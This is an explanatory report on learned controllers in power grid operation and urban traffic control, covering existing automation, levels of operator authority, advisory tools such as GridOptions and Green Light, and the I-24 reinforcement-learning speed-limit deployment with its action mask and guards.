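# Learned controllers in power grid dispatch and urban traffic control: safety, fallback and operator authority

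## How power grids and traffic signals are controlled today

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines and substations that carries electricity from producers to consumers. Urban traffic control is the system of signals, detectors, computers and staff that allocates road space at junctions and on busy roads. For most of the past century, engineers wrote the rules for both by hand. More recently, researchers and companies have built learned controllers, which are software trained on data or in simulation to choose control actions. Some now advise human operators, and in a few places they set signal timings, speed limits or voltages themselves. How much authority they should have depends a good deal on what they would replace, and the existing systems are older and more automatic than most people expect.

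### Balance, limits and the next failure

A grid stores almost no energy, so generators must supply power at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether supply matches demand. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares each of the continent's four large grids to one big machine, with its generators turning in step. The frequency is the speed of this machine, nominally 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows when supply falls short. Generators drop out every day, so small dips in frequency are routine, but a large uncorrected shortfall could lead to cascading outages or a complete collapse of frequency.

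*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists two constraints that operators must always respect besides balancing supply and demand. Voltage has to stay within a safe range, and each line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats and may sag dangerously close to the ground. Operators cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen town, because it divides among the lines according to physical laws. When one line goes out of service, its share moves immediately to the others and may overload them.

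Operators therefore plan for the next failure as well as the present load. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. For example, two identical lines might feed one town, each able to carry 100 megawatts. If each carries 60, both are within their limits, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120. The rule forbids running the lines at 60 megawatts each, even though no instrument shows anything wrong, unless the operators have a remedy that works fast enough.

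*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires transmission system operators, the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, to keep a list of failures to guard against. A grid is in the "normal" state if it would remain within limits after any failure on the list, given the countermeasures available to staff. It is in the "alert" state if all present readings are within limits but some listed failure would break a limit even with those countermeasures, and in the "emergency" state once a limit is already broken. Operators must repeat this check at least every 15 minutes. Because grid safety depends partly on the effects of failures that have not happened, a controller that used only present readings could move the grid into the alert state without overloading any line.

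### Grid control from milliseconds to tomorrow

Protection relays act first when a fault occurs on the grid. Each relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the readings match a short circuit. The relay detects the fault within milliseconds, and the breaker usually clears it in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take part in the decision.

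When a power station trips, the heavy rotors of the remaining generators give up some of their energy of motion, which slows the fall in frequency for the next few seconds. Governors then raise the generators' output. These are speed controls on individual generators, which NERC compares to cruise control in a car. With a typical setting, a governor raises output by about 1% of the generator's capacity for every 0.03 Hz that frequency drops. Governors act without a message from a control room. They stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. If frequency keeps falling anyway, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

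Bringing frequency back is the job of automatic generation control, central software that works over roughly one to ten minutes. Its telemetry usually reads the grid every two to six seconds. From those readings it computes a single number for its area, the area control error, or ACE. Leaving out small corrections for faulty meters and clocks, the formula is

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

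where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, fixes how much the area owes its neighbours when frequency strays. NERC gives an example. An area with B = −50 has arranged to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, while frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10, the second adds back 5, and the ACE is −5: the area ought to generate 5 megawatts more. The software sends raise or lower signals to power plants accordingly. Nothing in it is learned, and it has an effect on the grid every few seconds without anyone approving the individual signals.

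The next step is dispatch, in which optimisation software calculates how much each plant, battery or flexible load should produce or consume to minimise total cost within the limits. It does this every few minutes (five is common in large electricity markets). Staff supervise the result and can change it.

Human operators make more of the decisions when a line nears its limit. One remedy is redispatch, in which operators ask a plant on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and a plant on the other side to produce more. This works, but producers want compensation. The alternative is topology switching, which changes the path of the power. Operators can disconnect a line, or split a substation so that lines that used to meet at one point now meet at two. Van der Sar and colleagues describe such moves as nearly free but underused. Twenty switches with two positions each already allow more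 than a million arrangements, and each one changes flows across the network. Simulating them takes a lot of computation, so operators often rely on experience. Switching can also cause a failure or a short circuit, and the European Commission requires operators to weigh that risk.

The slowest layer is planning for the next day. Staff forecast demand, wind and sunshine, decide which plants should start up, and check that the grid can run without the lines that are out for maintenance. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, summarizes the operator's work as forecasting, scheduling and dispatching, all while asking "what if something goes wrong?"

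### Signals, and the box that watches them

Controlling traffic signals is easier than controlling a power grid in one respect, because a junction that performs badly mostly wastes people's time. But signals must never show green to two streams of traffic that would collide.

Engineers group traffic movements into signal phases, which are sets of movements that may have green at the same time. A simple crossroads may need only two phases, north–south and east–west, while PIARC, the World Road Association, counts up to eight at a busy junction with heavy turning traffic. Each phase has a minimum green time, long enough for waiting drivers to react and move off and for any pedestrians who cross during that phase to start crossing. A clearance time separates conflicting phases. It consists of yellow and usually a short period when every direction is red, so that the last vehicle can leave the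 junction before the next stream enters.

The controller in the roadside cabinet follows these rules, and separate hardware checks that it does. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City region, every junction has a conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, which overrides the controller and makes the signals flash if it detects an unsafe condition. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* specifies flashing red on all approaches in that case. The US national manual, as reproduced in roundabout-tech's *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, also requires a manual switch so that a person can start the flashing.

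The monitor checks only the signal lamps, so it works the same way whether the timings came from a hand-written plan, an optimiser or a neural network. It protects very well against one kind of error but not against others. For example, it would never trip if a controller left a side street on red for twenty minutes.

### Fixed, actuated and adaptive timing

The oldest way to set signal timings is with a fixed plan. An engineer counts traffic, calculates how long each phase should last, and loads one plan for the morning peak, another for midday and so on. These plans degrade as traffic changes, by about 3 per cent a year on average according to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a British government publication.

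Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors, normally wire loops under the road. Each approaching vehicle extends the green, and the phase ends when a long enough gap appears or when the green reaches a preset maximum. The logic is simple, and British engineers have relied on it since the Second World War. However, it responds only to traffic that has the green, so it can keep extending the green for a few cars while a long queue waits on the other road.

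Britain's Transport Research Laboratory developed MOVA in the 1980s to control signals at single junctions. According to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "MOVA" signal control system* (1997), MOVA first lets the queue clear, then calculates every half second whether a longer green would reduce delays and stops overall. It changes the signals once a longer green would no longer help. When the junction is overloaded, it instead times the signals to get as many vehicles through as possible.

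SCOOT, from the same laboratory, coordinates whole networks. Detectors upstream of each junction feed a model that predicts queues, and three optimisers make small changes to the timings to reduce predicted delays and stops. The first shifts the change between phases by one to four seconds. The second moves a junction's timings relative to its neighbours' in steps of four seconds, once per cycle. The third adjusts the length of the whole cycle, usually every five minutes. SCOOT uses small steps because earlier systems swapped entire plans in response to traffic, and the Traffic Advisory Leaflet records that the frequent swaps often disrupted the flow they were meant to help.

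The Australian system SCATS adjusts the same three quantities by a different method. Its detectors count vehicles and measure how densely they pass. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* explains that the detectors send this data to a central computer at the end of every green, and the computer then resets the timings. A 2010 National Academies Press review of adaptive systems classed SCATS as purely reactive, with adjustment rules and no traffic model, and found no hard evidence that predictive systems do better than reactive ones. SCATS now runs at more than 65,000 junctions in 33 countries, according to SCATS's *Who We Are*.

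On motorways, the nearest equivalent is the variable speed limit (VSL), a posted limit that changes with traffic. Software reads speeds and flows from roadside detectors and lowers the limit upstream of a queue, so that fewer drivers arrive at full speed behind stationary cars. Staff in a traffic management centre watch the cameras and handle situations the software was not built for. According to MARC, staff in some areas can order a different signal plan after a crash or during roadworks.

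### How a controller learns one junction

All of these methods use a rule that somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead develops the rule by trial and error. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. The resulting rule, called a policy, is a function that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a single hypothetical junction, using a fairly typical RL set-up.

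The state is the policy's input. Here it consists of eighteen numbers. Ten are the vehicle counts for the lanes approaching the junction, three in each direction on the main street and two in each direction on the cross street. The other eight record how long each phase has been green.

The policy chooses which signal phases get green next. In the American scheme that Kwesiga and colleagues follow, two compatible phases run at once, and eight such pairs are possible. The cross street cannot start until the main street has had its minimum green and both of its phases have finished. The policy still produces a probability for all eight pairs, but a fixed filter reduces the probability of any forbidden pair to practically zero before the software picks one. Because the filter enforces the junction's safety rules, the policy does not have to learn them.

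The reward is a score for how things went. For every vehicle near the junction, the software takes the delay so far, divides it by 300 seconds, and adds up the results with a minus sign. A car that has lost 30 seconds costs 0.1, and ten of them cost a full point. Training aims at the largest expected sum of rewards over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ = 0.99 in this case, so that a reward a hundred decisions away still counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. That is how a policy can come to accept some delay now in exchange for a shorter queue later.

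This trial and error takes place in a simulator, where it can do no harm. Kwesiga and colleagues used SUMO, which simulates each car individually. The simulator reports the state, the policy picks a pair of phases, the simulated cars move, and the program records the delay. At the end of each run, the training algorithm compares the results with the estimates of a second network, which is learning to predict future reward. The algorithm then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, with a cap that discourages large changes in any one update. RL training commonly takes thousands of such runs.

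The trained controller is a set of numerical weights, and nobody can read its rule from them as they can read MOVA's. It learned to control a simulated junction with no right turns, where drivers behaved according to SUMO's default settings, which the researchers did not calibrate. The design also assumes accurate counts for every lane, from cameras or from the vehicles themselves. Any of these assumptions may fail on a real street.

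Grid researchers use the same approach. The French transmission operator RTE publishes a simulator, Grid2Op, that advances in five-minute steps. The state describes how heavily loaded the lines are and how much power the plants produce. An action might reconnect a substation or redispatch a generator, and the designer chooses a reward, such as spare capacity on the lines.

### Which decisions could move

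A learned controller could in principle work at most of these layers, but the fastest ones are the least promising. Relays, governors and conflict monitors do narrow jobs using local measurements, engineers can test them exhaustively, and every layer above depends on them working correctly. Learned control has more to offer at the higher layers. On the grid, a policy could set voltages, tune frequency control, approximate the dispatch calculation when the full version takes too long, or search the huge number of possible topology changes. Much of the research on grid policies has grown out of a series of public competitions on topology control that RTE started in 2019. On the roads, a policy could replace MOVA at one junction or SCOOT across a district, and it could choose speed limits on a motorway.

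Much of grid and traffic control already happens without human approval, which debates about "letting AI run the grid" tend to overlook. Nobody approves a governor's response or SCOOT's four-second shifts, for example. It therefore matters which decisions a learned controller would take over, and whether a person or existing software makes them now. If a city replaces SCOOT with a trained policy, staff in the traffic centre keep the same powers, but the city loses a rule that its engineers can read and that decades of use have tested. If a grid company lets a policy switch substations, software takes over a decision from a certified operator. The company then loses the operator's judgement and a person who can answer for the decision. Because these losses differ, evidence that one is acceptable does little to show that the other is.

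### Five steps of authority

How far a decision has moved is a matter of degree. Five steps cover most of the arrangements that engineers use or propose.

1. **Offline study.** The controller runs only on simulated or historical data and touches nothing real. The junction of Kwesiga and colleagues belongs here, as does most of the published research on RL for grids and signals.

2. **Shadow mode.** The controller receives live data from the real grid or road, but the system only records its outputs. Engineers can then compare its choices with what operators or existing software did, and find out how it copes with broken detectors and late messages. They cannot observe what its choices would have led to, because the grid or the traffic responded to somebody else's.

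3. **Advisory mode.** The controller proposes an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. This is older than machine learning. The National Academies Press review describes a New York system that fed detector data into a traffic simulation, tried out several control strategies within a quarter of an hour, and then waited for someone to confirm the chosen one by hand.

4. **Closed loop with a person watching.** Actions take effect without individual approval, while somebody follows events and can step in. Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, describe a trial of this kind with an optimisation algorithm, not a learned one, at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. For two hours around noon on four days in June 2021, the algorithm sent out new green times, waiting four minutes between rounds. Researchers and city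 engineers watched through cameras and live connections to the signal controllers, and each day they put the old timings back afterwards.

5. **Closed loop without a person watching.** Actions take effect and nobody is following them as they happen. Governors have always worked like this. SCOOT can too: the Traffic Advisory Leaflet notes that it does not need an operator's full-time attention, and that the system can pass a fault to the maintenance contractor while the control room is empty.

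The same controller can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It might shift green times by a few seconds on its own but need approval to change the order of the phases, or act alone at night and only advise during the evening peak. The formal level of autonomy does not always match practice. If an operator accepts every proposal within two seconds, the software is in effect making the decisions, even though it is formally in advisory mode. A supervisor watching forty junctions on one screen may not notice when one goes wrong.

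## The view that learned systems should advise and people should decide

On this view, learned systems may search for good actions and recommend them, but grid operators and traffic engineers should keep making the decisions that now take human judgement, such as splitting a substation or retiming a junction. Its supporters don't object to existing automation such as governors and automatic generation control.

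### Why a person should have the last word

The argument usually starts with accountability. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a control-room assistant built on a large language model, and keeps a human operator in the final decision because the assistant is "not legally accountable" and cannot carry out its own suggestions. A North American transmission operator, by contrast, has passed NERC's exam, has trained at length on one particular grid, and can explain and answer for a switching decision that goes wrong. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) likewise states that "Humans remain accountable". Bessa coordinates AI4REALNET, an EU research project whose partners include France's RTE and TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and a large part of the German one.

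Another worry is that a learned system may fail in situations its training didn't cover. Choi lists "extreme or edge cases" among the main hurdles to using AI in grid operation. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) gives this some support. The researchers used an RL policy that had won one of RTE's competitions to plan a day's switching on a simulated grid. They then simulated forecast errors, rather than emergencies, by changing the wind output, for example adding 25% in the east and removing 25% in the west. Over three quarters of the switching actions still left the grid less congested than doing nothing would have, but a small share made the overloads much worse, which the researchers call potentially disastrous. However, the experiment does not show that a person would have spotted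 the bad actions beforehand, and the researchers propose building a robustness check into the tool.

One advantage of leaving decisions to people is that they can improvise. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, reports on two half-shifts in a TenneT control room, during which a line became congested although no forecast had predicted it. The senior operator quickly isolated a section of the grid to reroute the power, then worked back through several separate systems to find the cause. The rerouting relieved the congestion but temporarily left the grid at higher risk. This is one case, and nobody knows what software would have done in the operator's place.

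People who hold this view also argue that advice captures much of the benefit at little risk. Most of the gain from topology switching comes from finding a good arrangement, and a person can order the switching once software has found it. In simulations by Fuxjäger and colleagues, the operator could set how much weight the tool gave to switching over redispatch. At the middle setting, its plans needed only about a fifth as much redispatch as plans without switching. Half an hour of human review also does little harm if the plan is for the next day. Jacquemart (2026), a director at RTE, explains in *Power Systems, Flexibility and AI* that RTE makes its most important decisions in advance.

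### From forecast to switching plan

TenneT's GridOptions is the clearest case of an advisory tool in operational use. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. The software takes the grid model and the next day's forecasts of production and consumption. For each time step, it calculates the power flows under every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure. It discards arrangements that would overload a line and gives priority to those that stay safe for many hours in a row.

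The software then links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. Which plan is best depends on how much weight an operator gives to low line loading compared with, say, few switching operations. GridOptions therefore draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best plans for each. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways, and recalculates them with the slower, more exact simulator that TenneT's operators already use.

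The operator sees a table of plans. For every hour, it lists the highest line loading and the number of substations to switch, with a yellow or red warning where loading is too high. The default plan, with the substations in their normal arrangement, appears alongside. The operator can open any plan to see the loading after each failure and a diagram of the switches to move. If the operator accepts a plan, control-room staff arrange the switching themselves, partly by telephone. If the operator rejects all the proposed plans, the grid keeps its default arrangement until somebody finds another remedy.

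GridOptions, which TenneT calls AI, is an optimiser with no trained policy, so it is better evidence about how people work with advice than about learned control. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, to be updated perhaps once a month, and the software tested that list against each day's forecast. It did not offer new plans every day because computing them took too long and operators need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. Faster methods are arriving, though they won't help operators absorb more plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT's data to show that a complete search is feasible and finds useful plans that an evolutionary search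 missed.

A similar tool from Elia Group, which owns transmission operators in Belgium and Germany, is on trial with planners at two European operators. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes how the tool repeatedly makes random changes to the grid's arrangement and keeps the promising ones, testing tens of thousands of arrangements per second. A full power-flow calculation then screens the best candidates before planners see them. The whole run takes under 15 minutes, which leaves planners time to review the results within the roughly 30 minutes they have for this step in Belgium, or 45 in Germany. The tool does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability (whether generators stay in step after a disturbance) and leaves any such studies to the operators. Human review is therefore part of the safety case,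 and an operator who skipped it would leave these risks unchecked. NESO, Britain's system operator, found topology tools partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage.

Trained policies are further from use in control rooms. RTE researchers set out the idea of a learning assistant in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), arguing that operators face too much information and too many separate applications. Bessa's slides from February 2026 describe a successor that is still in testing. It combines RL policies with a module that predicts when a policy is about to fail, and the partners planned to integrate the parts on a machine at RTE in April.

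In a demonstration for a Berlin conference in September, Jendrian (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, uses RL policies to propose remedies after a grid component has failed. The demonstration builds on PowSyBl, an open-source program for modelling grids and simulating failures. According to LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026), RTE uses PowSyBl across its grid operations, and TenneT put a system based on it into production in March 2026.

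These policies take as input the voltages, the loading of each line, the power entering and leaving the grid, and the switch positions. A filter called an action mask limits them to valid moves: splitting a substation, moving equipment to another busbar (the conductor that joins lines inside a substation), or connecting or disconnecting a line. During training, PowSyBl's security analysis simulates a failure, applies the proposed remedy and recalculates the flows, so the policy learns from the same type of N-1 calculation that operators rely on.

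The operator's screen shows a map with lines coloured by loading, substation diagrams and plots of the forecast. From a control panel, the operator can run the security analysis and see what the proposed remedy would do. The grid is a benchmark model, so the operator's choice doesn't affect real equipment. The analysis would catch a remedy that overloads another line, which is a large improvement on trusting the policy without a check. But it can only catch problems that the simulation covers, and TenneT uses PowSyBl mainly for static security, with short circuits and dynamic behaviour left for other engines.

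### Language models in the control room

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, has gone furthest in putting language models to daily use, but not for controlling equipment. Its tool, Genie, reviews requests to take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, gives CAISO's position that "operators will retain final decision authority and AI suggestions will remain advisory".

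Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the Genie software with CAISO, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie is now live. Each night it processes more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It compares them with past requests, checks their effects on the grid model and the market, and flags anomalies. When reviewers start work, they have a report with the evidence for each recommendation, and they decide what to do. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time across teams, so Genie could save a lot of time, but Khuhro doesn't say how many hours it has saved. A missed anomaly could still cause problems later, because operators rely on the outage records in real time.

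The eGridGPT project works closer to live operation but remains a research prototype. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) describes its alarm tool, which is meant for times when a control room may receive a thousand alarms an hour. The software collects the alarms, looks up the operating instructions, runs simulations and presents each suggested step to the operator as a yes-or-no question. If lines are overloading, for example, the question is whether to rerun the power-flow calculation, which takes only a little computing time. If frequency is falling, the question is whether to redispatch generation, which would change what power stations produce.

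### Signal timings that engineers can refuse

Google's Green Light applies the same arrangement to traffic signals, and cities use it routinely. It uses anonymised movement data from phones. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* explains that the software works out a junction's current signal sequence from this data and looks for changes that would reduce delay and idling. Most changes are small, such as moving a few seconds of green from one phase to another or adjusting the timing between neighbouring junctions. A suggestion requires four to six weeks of data, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association.

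Google Research's *Green Light* describes a dashboard where city engineers see each suggestion with the traffic trends behind it and can accept or reject it. Popular Science notes that engineers who accept a suggestion have to enter the new timings in their own control system themselves, which Google says can take as little as five minutes. The software later measures and reports the effect. If engineers reject a suggestion, the old timings stay in place.

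The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that Boston had retimed 114 junctions on Green Light's advice, and the Eno Center puts the total at more than a quarter of the city's 900 signals. The City of Boston also says that 18 cities use the system and that its own traffic centre typically makes over 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month. Green Light is among the applications best suited to the advisory view because it improves the underlying signal plans and leaves those adjustments to the centre. With such plans, a few days' wait for an engineer hardly matters, and a poor choice mostly just delays drivers.

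### When acceptance becomes routine

Critics turn the accountability argument against its supporters. They object that when operators routinely accept advice, the software is in effect making the decisions while the operators take the blame. Operators do face pressure to stop checking. Koster found that they cross-check forecasts and their own choices because they bear the responsibility, but that this takes a great deal of time and attention.

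Supporters of this view reply that the tool's design matters. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, who include RTE and TenneT staff, argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that tools should present evidence for and against several options. An operator then has to compare them and choose, which should reduce both blind acceptance and blind refusal. GridOptions works this way, while Green Light and the eGridGPT alarm tool give single suggestions to accept or reject.

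There is little evidence so far that this arrangement works. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Everyone completed the tasks, some with help, and trust averaged 69 out of 100. But the researchers acknowledge that they included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, so the study did not test whether operators would catch its mistakes.

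Acceptance rates would help a little, but Viebahn and colleagues give none for GridOptions, Khuhro gives none for Genie, and Boston's totals exclude the suggestions its engineers rejected. A 95% acceptance rate could result from either excellent advice or inattentive staff, so a more useful measure is how often people reject bad advice. Operators do at least object to some suggestions. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes an optimiser tested on past situations in the German grid. Operators said that some of its actions might not be worth the effort of, for instance, coordinating with power-plant staff, which the optimiser could not take into account.

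Advice can also fail because operators lack time to use it. The Swiss grid company Swissgrid built a tool to recommend which reserve power to buy when supply and demand diverge. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that staff hardly used it, partly because it took too long, and that Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use. In 2025 the company removed the approval step and let the software activate the reserves itself.

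Some of the organisations that now insist on advice may also move towards automation. AI4REALNET lists autonomous AI among its research goals, alongside AI-assisted human control. Kroposki's plans for the future control room include "automation especially in emergency condition". The argument from rare events gives the strongest reason for a person to decide in emergencies, but that is also when a person has the least time. An operator can spend an evening comparing plans for the next day, but cannot do that while a line is overheating.

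## The view that a learned controller may act alone within fixed limits

Some decisions are too frequent for a person to approve each one. Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee, has 67 overhead speed-limit signs, and software chooses a limit for each of them every 30 seconds, which adds up to about 190,000 choices a day. A learned controller took over these choices on 8 March 2024. On this view, the controller can act without human approval as long as fixed checks outside the controller block every dangerous output. A bad choice would then reduce efficiency but not safety.

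One reason for this view is that a guard is much easier to examine than a policy, because an engineer can read its one line of arithmetic and test it on every possible input. The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet already works on this principle. The argument depends on whether engineers can write down every danger as a limit on the controller's actions. I-24 is a good test case because the developers have published the algorithm, the checks and six months of results.

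### Five numbers in, one speed limit out

The signs hang about half a mile apart over 17 miles of road, 34 of them westbound and 33 eastbound. Each sign has its own controller, but all 67 use the same policy (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*). The policy takes five numbers as input. Two are the speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the detector) measured by a radar unit, usually just beyond the sign. Two more are the same measurements for the next sign upstream, and the fifth is the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream.

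The controllers therefore choose in sequence, starting at the downstream end, and the limits they choose pass information about a queue upstream. The policy sets each sign to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour (mph), with the same limit for every lane. The radar data are averages over 90 seconds.

The reward comes from an earlier paper by the same group. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, add up three terms:

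reward = 0.2 × congestion term + 0.3 × step term + 0.5 × speed term

The congestion term is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows any limit other than 30 mph. Otherwise it is zero. The step term rewards limits that fall gradually from sign to sign. If a limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, this term becomes a penalty of 2 points for every 10 mph of difference. The speed term rises from 0 to 1 as traffic goes from a standstill to 70 mph.

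If traffic is moving at 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30, showing 30 here too scores about 0.16, all from the speed term. Showing 50 loses 2 points for ignoring the congestion and 1.2 for the 20 mph step, which brings the total to about −3. This scoring strongly discourages abrupt steps but doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid them, so the developers added hard checks.

### From eight simulated signs to live traffic

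The policy was trained on a simulated seven-mile stretch of I-24 with eight controlled signs, all upstream of a busy slip road. Heavy traffic built up a queue in the first simulated hour, then the inflow halved in the second and the queue cleared. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though these drivers also slow the cars behind them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy, without retraining it, on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs. One scenario had two bottlenecks, and in two others 50% and 100% of drivers obeyed the signs. They report that the method improved safety, measured by variation in speed, by 63.4% compared with no control. It also improved mobility, measured by queue length, by 58.6% compared with the rule-based algorithm then in use on I-24.

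The team trained the controller in simulation partly because it had no field data. Supply problems had delayed the signs and radar units until June 2023, according to the Tennessee transport department's own evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025). The report advises future projects to wait until devices and data are complete. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) passes this advice on to other agencies.

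Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, compared the policy's inputs on ten real days with those from ten simulation runs. Real inputs differed more from simulated ones than they did from one real day to another. The researchers call the policy robust to this mismatch because its outputs still passed the guards most of the time, but passing the guards is a weak test of robustness.

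From 1 January 2024, the policy ran in shadow mode, receiving live radar data but not controlling the signs. The team adjusted the policy until they were satisfied with its behaviour, then connected it to the signs. Every later version has gone through a similar process. Engineers at Vanderbilt University, which developed the policy, first run the new version on live data for about a month without letting it control anything. The transport department then connects it to a copy of its traffic software and works through a checklist of expected responses. After release, a duplicate at Vanderbilt runs alongside the live system so that engineers notice disruptions quickly.

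By December 2024 the team had put 16 software releases through this process. They included new functions, new data feeds and refinements to the speed-limit algorithm, so results from several months of operation may combine more than one version. Castro and Barbour write that the system is "now learning from real-world scenarios", which could suggest that the policy changes by itself while in use. The Vanderbilt researchers describe a more cautious process, in which the policy is trained in simulation and changed through tested releases.

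### The mask and the three guards

The first check is an action mask, which runs before the policy selects a speed limit. The US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where the signs warn of slower traffic, so the mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream. If the downstream sign shows 40, the mask removes 60 and 70, leaving 30, 40 and 50. Limits may rise by any amount, because a driver leaving a queue doesn't need to brake.

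The next check, the speed-matching guard, exists because the traffic centre wants limits that it can easily explain to drivers. It acts only when the policy picks one of the two extremes:

- **The policy picks 30.** The guard rounds the measured traffic speed up to the next multiple of 10 and shows that instead, but never more than 10 mph above the downstream limit. With traffic at 47 mph and 50 posted downstream, the sign shows 50. With 30 posted downstream, it shows 40.
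- **The policy picks 70 while occupancy is above a threshold.** The guard again shows the rounded traffic speed, so with traffic at 43 mph the sign shows 50.

Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass through unchanged.

Another guard caps each sign at its legal maximum. Most signs may show 70, but some have a maximum of 65 or 55, and staff can set lower maximums for roadworks or special events. If the policy picks 70 where the maximum is 55, the sign shows 55.

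The last guard removes a "bounce", a single sign with a higher limit than both of its neighbours. A driver who passed 30, then 60, then 50 would speed up only to slow down again half a mile later. The guard replaces the middle limit with the higher of its two neighbours, which gives 30, 50, 50. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues used the lower neighbour, which would give 30, 30, 50. That also removes the bounce but cuts the middle limit by 30 mph, probably to far below the speed of the traffic there.

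### Whether one guard can undo another

Although the checks run one after another, neither speed matching nor the bounce guard can break the 10 mph rule that the mask enforces. When speed matching replaces a 30, its formula applies the same ceiling as the mask, and when it replaces a 70, the mask has already ensured that the next sign shows at least 60. The bounce guard only lowers a limit that already met the rule, and never below the limit on the sign before it.

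Applying the legal maximum can create a drop between signs that the mask is meant to prevent. Suppose traffic is flowing freely and staff set a maximum of 50 mph at one sign for roadworks. The policy picks 70 for every sign, and the guard cuts that one sign to 50. The sign just before it still shows 70, so drivers meet a drop of 20 mph. In the published sequence, the mask runs before the guard and doesn't run again. The manual's rule may not cover this case, because it concerns signs that warn of slower traffic, and staff could lower the preceding signs themselves. A simple fix is to apply each sign's maximum before the speed for the next sign upstream is chosen.

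The traffic centre's own software, SmartWay CS, provides a further check. It receives the learned controller's speed limits and verifies that they break no constraint before posting them. This check is valuable because an error in the Vanderbilt software may not be in SmartWay too, so SmartWay might catch the 20 mph drop. Zhang and colleagues don't list the constraints that SmartWay checks or say what the signs show if a set of limits fails.

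The software around the policy has less freedom with other decisions. Staff decide on lane closures, and an operator interviewed by Castro and Barbour's team said that the software emails the towns along the route for confirmation before signal timings change to handle diverted traffic. Speed limits are the only output issued too often for people to confirm each one. They are also the only output for which drivers provide a further safeguard, since drivers can see the road and choose their own speed. Substations have no similar safeguard against a wrong switching order.

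### What the 98% figure measures

The best-known result from this research is that the policy operates up to 98% of the time without intervention from the guards. The figure covers about 34 million decisions between March and September 2024. It is the share of outputs that passed the three guards unchanged after the mask had removed the forbidden options. It excludes signs with lower legal maximums, where the guard intervenes whenever traffic is light. With all signs included, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound.

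The guards corrected outputs most often when traffic was heaviest. At signs with a 70 mph maximum, 93% of outputs passed without correction in the westbound morning peak and 86.5% in the eastbound afternoon peak. Most of the corrections in those hours came from speed matching.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of safety. A policy that showed 60 mph on all of these signs at all times would score 100%, because it would never break the 10 mph rule, trigger speed matching or cause a bounce, but it would give drivers no warning of a stationary queue.

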